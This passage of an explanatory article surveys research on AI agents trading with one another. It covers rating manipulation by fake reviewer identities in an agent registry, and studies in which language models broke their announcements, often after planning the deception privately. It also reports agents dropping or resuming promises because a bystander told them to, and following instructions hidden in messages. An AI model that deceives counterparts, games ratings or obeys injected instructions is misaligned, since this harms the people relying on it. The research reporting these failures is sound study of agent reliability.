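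Much of this could be innocent. People reserve names they do not use, and some platforms register agents in bulk for their customers. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. But the number of registrations is a poor guide to how many agents are offering services. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations and little activity.

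The ratings have more serious problems. Reviewers choose their own labels and scales, so an average can mix scores out of 5, scores out of 100 and even an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry's summary function takes a plain mean and barely restricts the values. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

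Limiting ratings to a range of 0 to 100 would not help much. An agent with n ratings that average m needs n(90 − m)/10 further ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. With four ratings that average 80, it needs four more, which together cost about one cent on Base. In practice, the median agent needed only one. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments, about 259 times the cost of one rating.

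To look for false identities, Xiong and colleagues traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer, and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to a common source. A common source suggests false identities but does not prove them, since strangers might receive their first coins from the same exchange. The reviewers' behaviour adds to the suspicion. The largest groups moved systematically through many agents, reusing the same scores and labels, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

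Almost no ratings came with proof of a payment or a link to a task. The researchers also checked whether reviewers on Base had made payments without mentioning them. Only 6.2% had made even one transfer of the type that x402 payments in the main dollar-backed token require. Neither finding depends on how the study identified false reviewers.

A should therefore give C's public score almost no weight. A dishonest C would gain 16 from the trade and can buy a top rating for less than a cent. If honest and dishonest agents can both afford the same score, it should not change A's estimate of C's reliability.

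Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry link each rating to a real transaction, use medians, limit each reviewer's influence and treat reviewers with a common funder as one. They also recommend making a score more expensive to influence when more money depends on it. Requiring a real transaction would help, but C could still have its false identities buy its services, and would get the money back minus fees. Grouping reviewers by funder would miss attackers who are careful enough to fund each identity separately.

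A could use the registry more safely by ignoring reviews from strangers. The summary function takes a list of reviewers, so A can name only agents that it has reason to trust, such as B. B can then use the registry to vouch for C, but A needs a link to B first.

*AgentValve* (2026) proposes a payment system that includes such links and limits what false identities can gain in the same way a credit network does. The TrustChain draft applies a similar approach to scores. Both are only designs so far.

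### Promises that nothing enforces

C might keep its word even if A has no useful information about C. In the catering experiments, some agents broke unenforced contracts far more often than others, and researchers have found similarly wide variation in simpler games.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six games with three to five players. In one game, each player contributes up to five tokens to a fund that grows and is then shared equally, so a player does best by giving nothing while the others give. Each model saw all the players' announcements, including its own, and then privately chose what to do. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. In games with only two possible actions, they did so more than 70% of the time when they could gain from it.

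The 56.6% is not quite a rate of broken promises, because the experimenters assigned the models' announcements and nothing penalised the models for departing from them. Some departures were also harmless. In one game, a bar is pleasant only if fewer than half the players go, and a player that announced it would stay home can sometimes go without making the group worse off.

A second experiment comes closer to real promises. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had three models play six games over ten rounds, and recorded each model's private plan, public announcement and final action. Most of the broken announcements were planned in private beforehand, including more than 90% of those in the conditions with the most deception. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another.

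This makes records of past dealings less useful, because B's experience of C in one kind of deal may be a poor guide to C's behavior in another. Inspection looks more promising. If B could read C's private plan before A delivered, B would catch most of these lies, at least until models learned to hide such plans.

The models also differed in whether they treated announcements as binding, which led to gaps in earnings that lasted from the first round to the tenth. A and C may therefore need to agree on what counts as a promise before either relies on one.

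### Contracts, mediators and reputation

The best comparison of remedies so far is *CoopEval* (2026), by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older GPT-4o, played four games in which each player gains by cheating but all do better if everyone cooperates. In one game, which resembles the trade between A and C, the first player decides whether to invest, and the second decides whether to share the proceeds or keep them. The models played in every possible combination, three times each, and made more than 50,000 decisions.

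The researchers then tested four changes to the rules. In the first, agents played the same partner repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. In the second, they met a new partner each round and could see that partner's recent actions. In the third, each agent proposed a mediator, which would choose moves for all who delegated to it. In the fourth, each agent proposed a contract, which would transfer points between players depending on what they did. In the last two versions, the agents voted on the proposals and then decided whether to use the winner.

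In the results below, 0 means that all the models cheat and 1 means that they all cooperate fully. The last column comes from a simulation in which the models that earn more gradually replace the others.

| What the agents had | Average result | After the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Records of a partner's actions and of those it had met | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Records of a partner's actions only | 0.32 | not calculated |
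| Repeated play with one partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| A contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no remedy, all the models except GPT-4o cheated almost every time. With contracts or mediators they mostly cooperated, and usually explained this as a way to earn more for themselves. This suits A, because it does not have to assume that C has any goodwill.

The reputation result may be the most relevant to public registries. The reputation records were accurate and free, unlike those in ERC-8004, but they worked worse than any other remedy. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. The margins of error are wide, and models trained to use such records might do much better. But making a registry's records accurate would not be enough if its users draw the wrong conclusions from them.

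Contracts were harder to write for the investment game than for most of the other games. Claude's proposals would have made cooperation a stable outcome 83% of the time, compared with 50 to 67% for the other models' proposals. But one good proposal was often enough, because the agents could vote for it.

The experiment's own software carried out every contract and ran every mediator. The results therefore show that agents will use a trustworthy enforcer when they have one, but not whether they can find one.

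*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* compares different ways of writing a contract. Two agents cross a board of coloured squares, using a chip of the matching colour for each step. Each starts with mostly chips of one colour, so they often need each other's. They can promise to use their own chips for some of the other's later steps, but nothing enforces these promises. Six models played against copies of themselves on 80 boards, mostly once per board.

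Without a contract, the agents failed to honour 32% of these promises when they fell due. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. These figures measure reliability rather than honesty, because they include agents that had run out of chips. A would lose its 10 whether the other agent had run out of chips or had chosen to break its promise.

The agents could also negotiate a binding contract before the game began, and they reached agreement 86% of the time. In one version, a program transferred the chips automatically, and an agent that could not supply the chips it owed lost all its points. In another, the contract was the text of the negotiation, and a separate model judged whether that text covered each move. On boards where the two agents needed each other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the program and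 46% with the text.

The contracts covered about the same number of squares in both versions, but agents with a text contract made fewer additional deals afterwards. They seem to have relied too heavily on an agreement that did not quite get them to the goal. A program may be useful partly because it shows what a contract leaves out.

On boards where only one player needed help, contracts written as programs raised the weaker player's score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. An agent in A's position that didn't need the deal might decline to pay for such a contract, even though the pair would earn more with it.

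Two other projects support the same conclusion but offer less evidence. *FRP-38*, from the blockchain-market research group Flashbots, tested commitment devices with Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and a game about harvesting apples. It reports large gains in the simpler games and mixed results in more complicated ones, but gives no sample sizes or figures. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an interview published by the British research funder ARIA, Samuele Marro describes work in which two agents negotiated an agreement and turned it into a smart contract. He says that such enforcement "cannot be undermined", which is too strong for any promise that depends on facts outside the ledger. The interview gives no games, models or success rates.

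### Agents that agree too easily

A binding contract holds even if an agent agreed to it by mistake. In the apple game, Flashbots found that GPT-4 sometimes proposed or accepted limits on picking nearby apples even where apples were plentiful, then picked them and incurred the penalty. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports a similar weakness in 9,840 simulated negotiations between buyers and suppliers. The weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the strongest. An owner can prevent most such losses with a simple program that checks the profit before the agent signs.

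Agents may also choose poorly under well-designed rules. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 auctions with each of two models, under rules that make it best for bidders to state exactly what an item is worth to them. One model did so in every auction, while the other did so in only 3.3% of them, although it usually came close. A mechanism that is safe for a perfectly rational agent may therefore not be safe for C, and A cannot assume that C will respond to a deposit or penalty as the theory predicts.

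Agents can also believe other agents too readily. Hu and Rong point out that language models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to and may follow instructions hidden in a message. Someone could therefore get an agent with an excellent record to act out of character, and neither its credentials nor reports from its past partners would show the risk.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests one form of this weakness in conversations with several participants. Only the creditor, the party to whom an agent made a promise, should be able to release the agent from it. Larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped their promises when anyone told them directly that they could. Smaller models made the opposite mistake and kept promises that the creditor had released. Nearly all the models also resumed a released promise when a bystander told them to.

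In the trade, A could lose its 13 if a stranger told C that the debt no longer stands, even if C had fully intended to pay. When the models were told who may release a promise, they stopped deferring to the wrong people. They also needed a record of whether the promise was still in force, to stop bystanders from reviving it after its release. An agent can keep that record itself, without relying on an outside source. If B has guaranteed the debt, the record must also show when B has paid A, because from then on C may owe the money to B.
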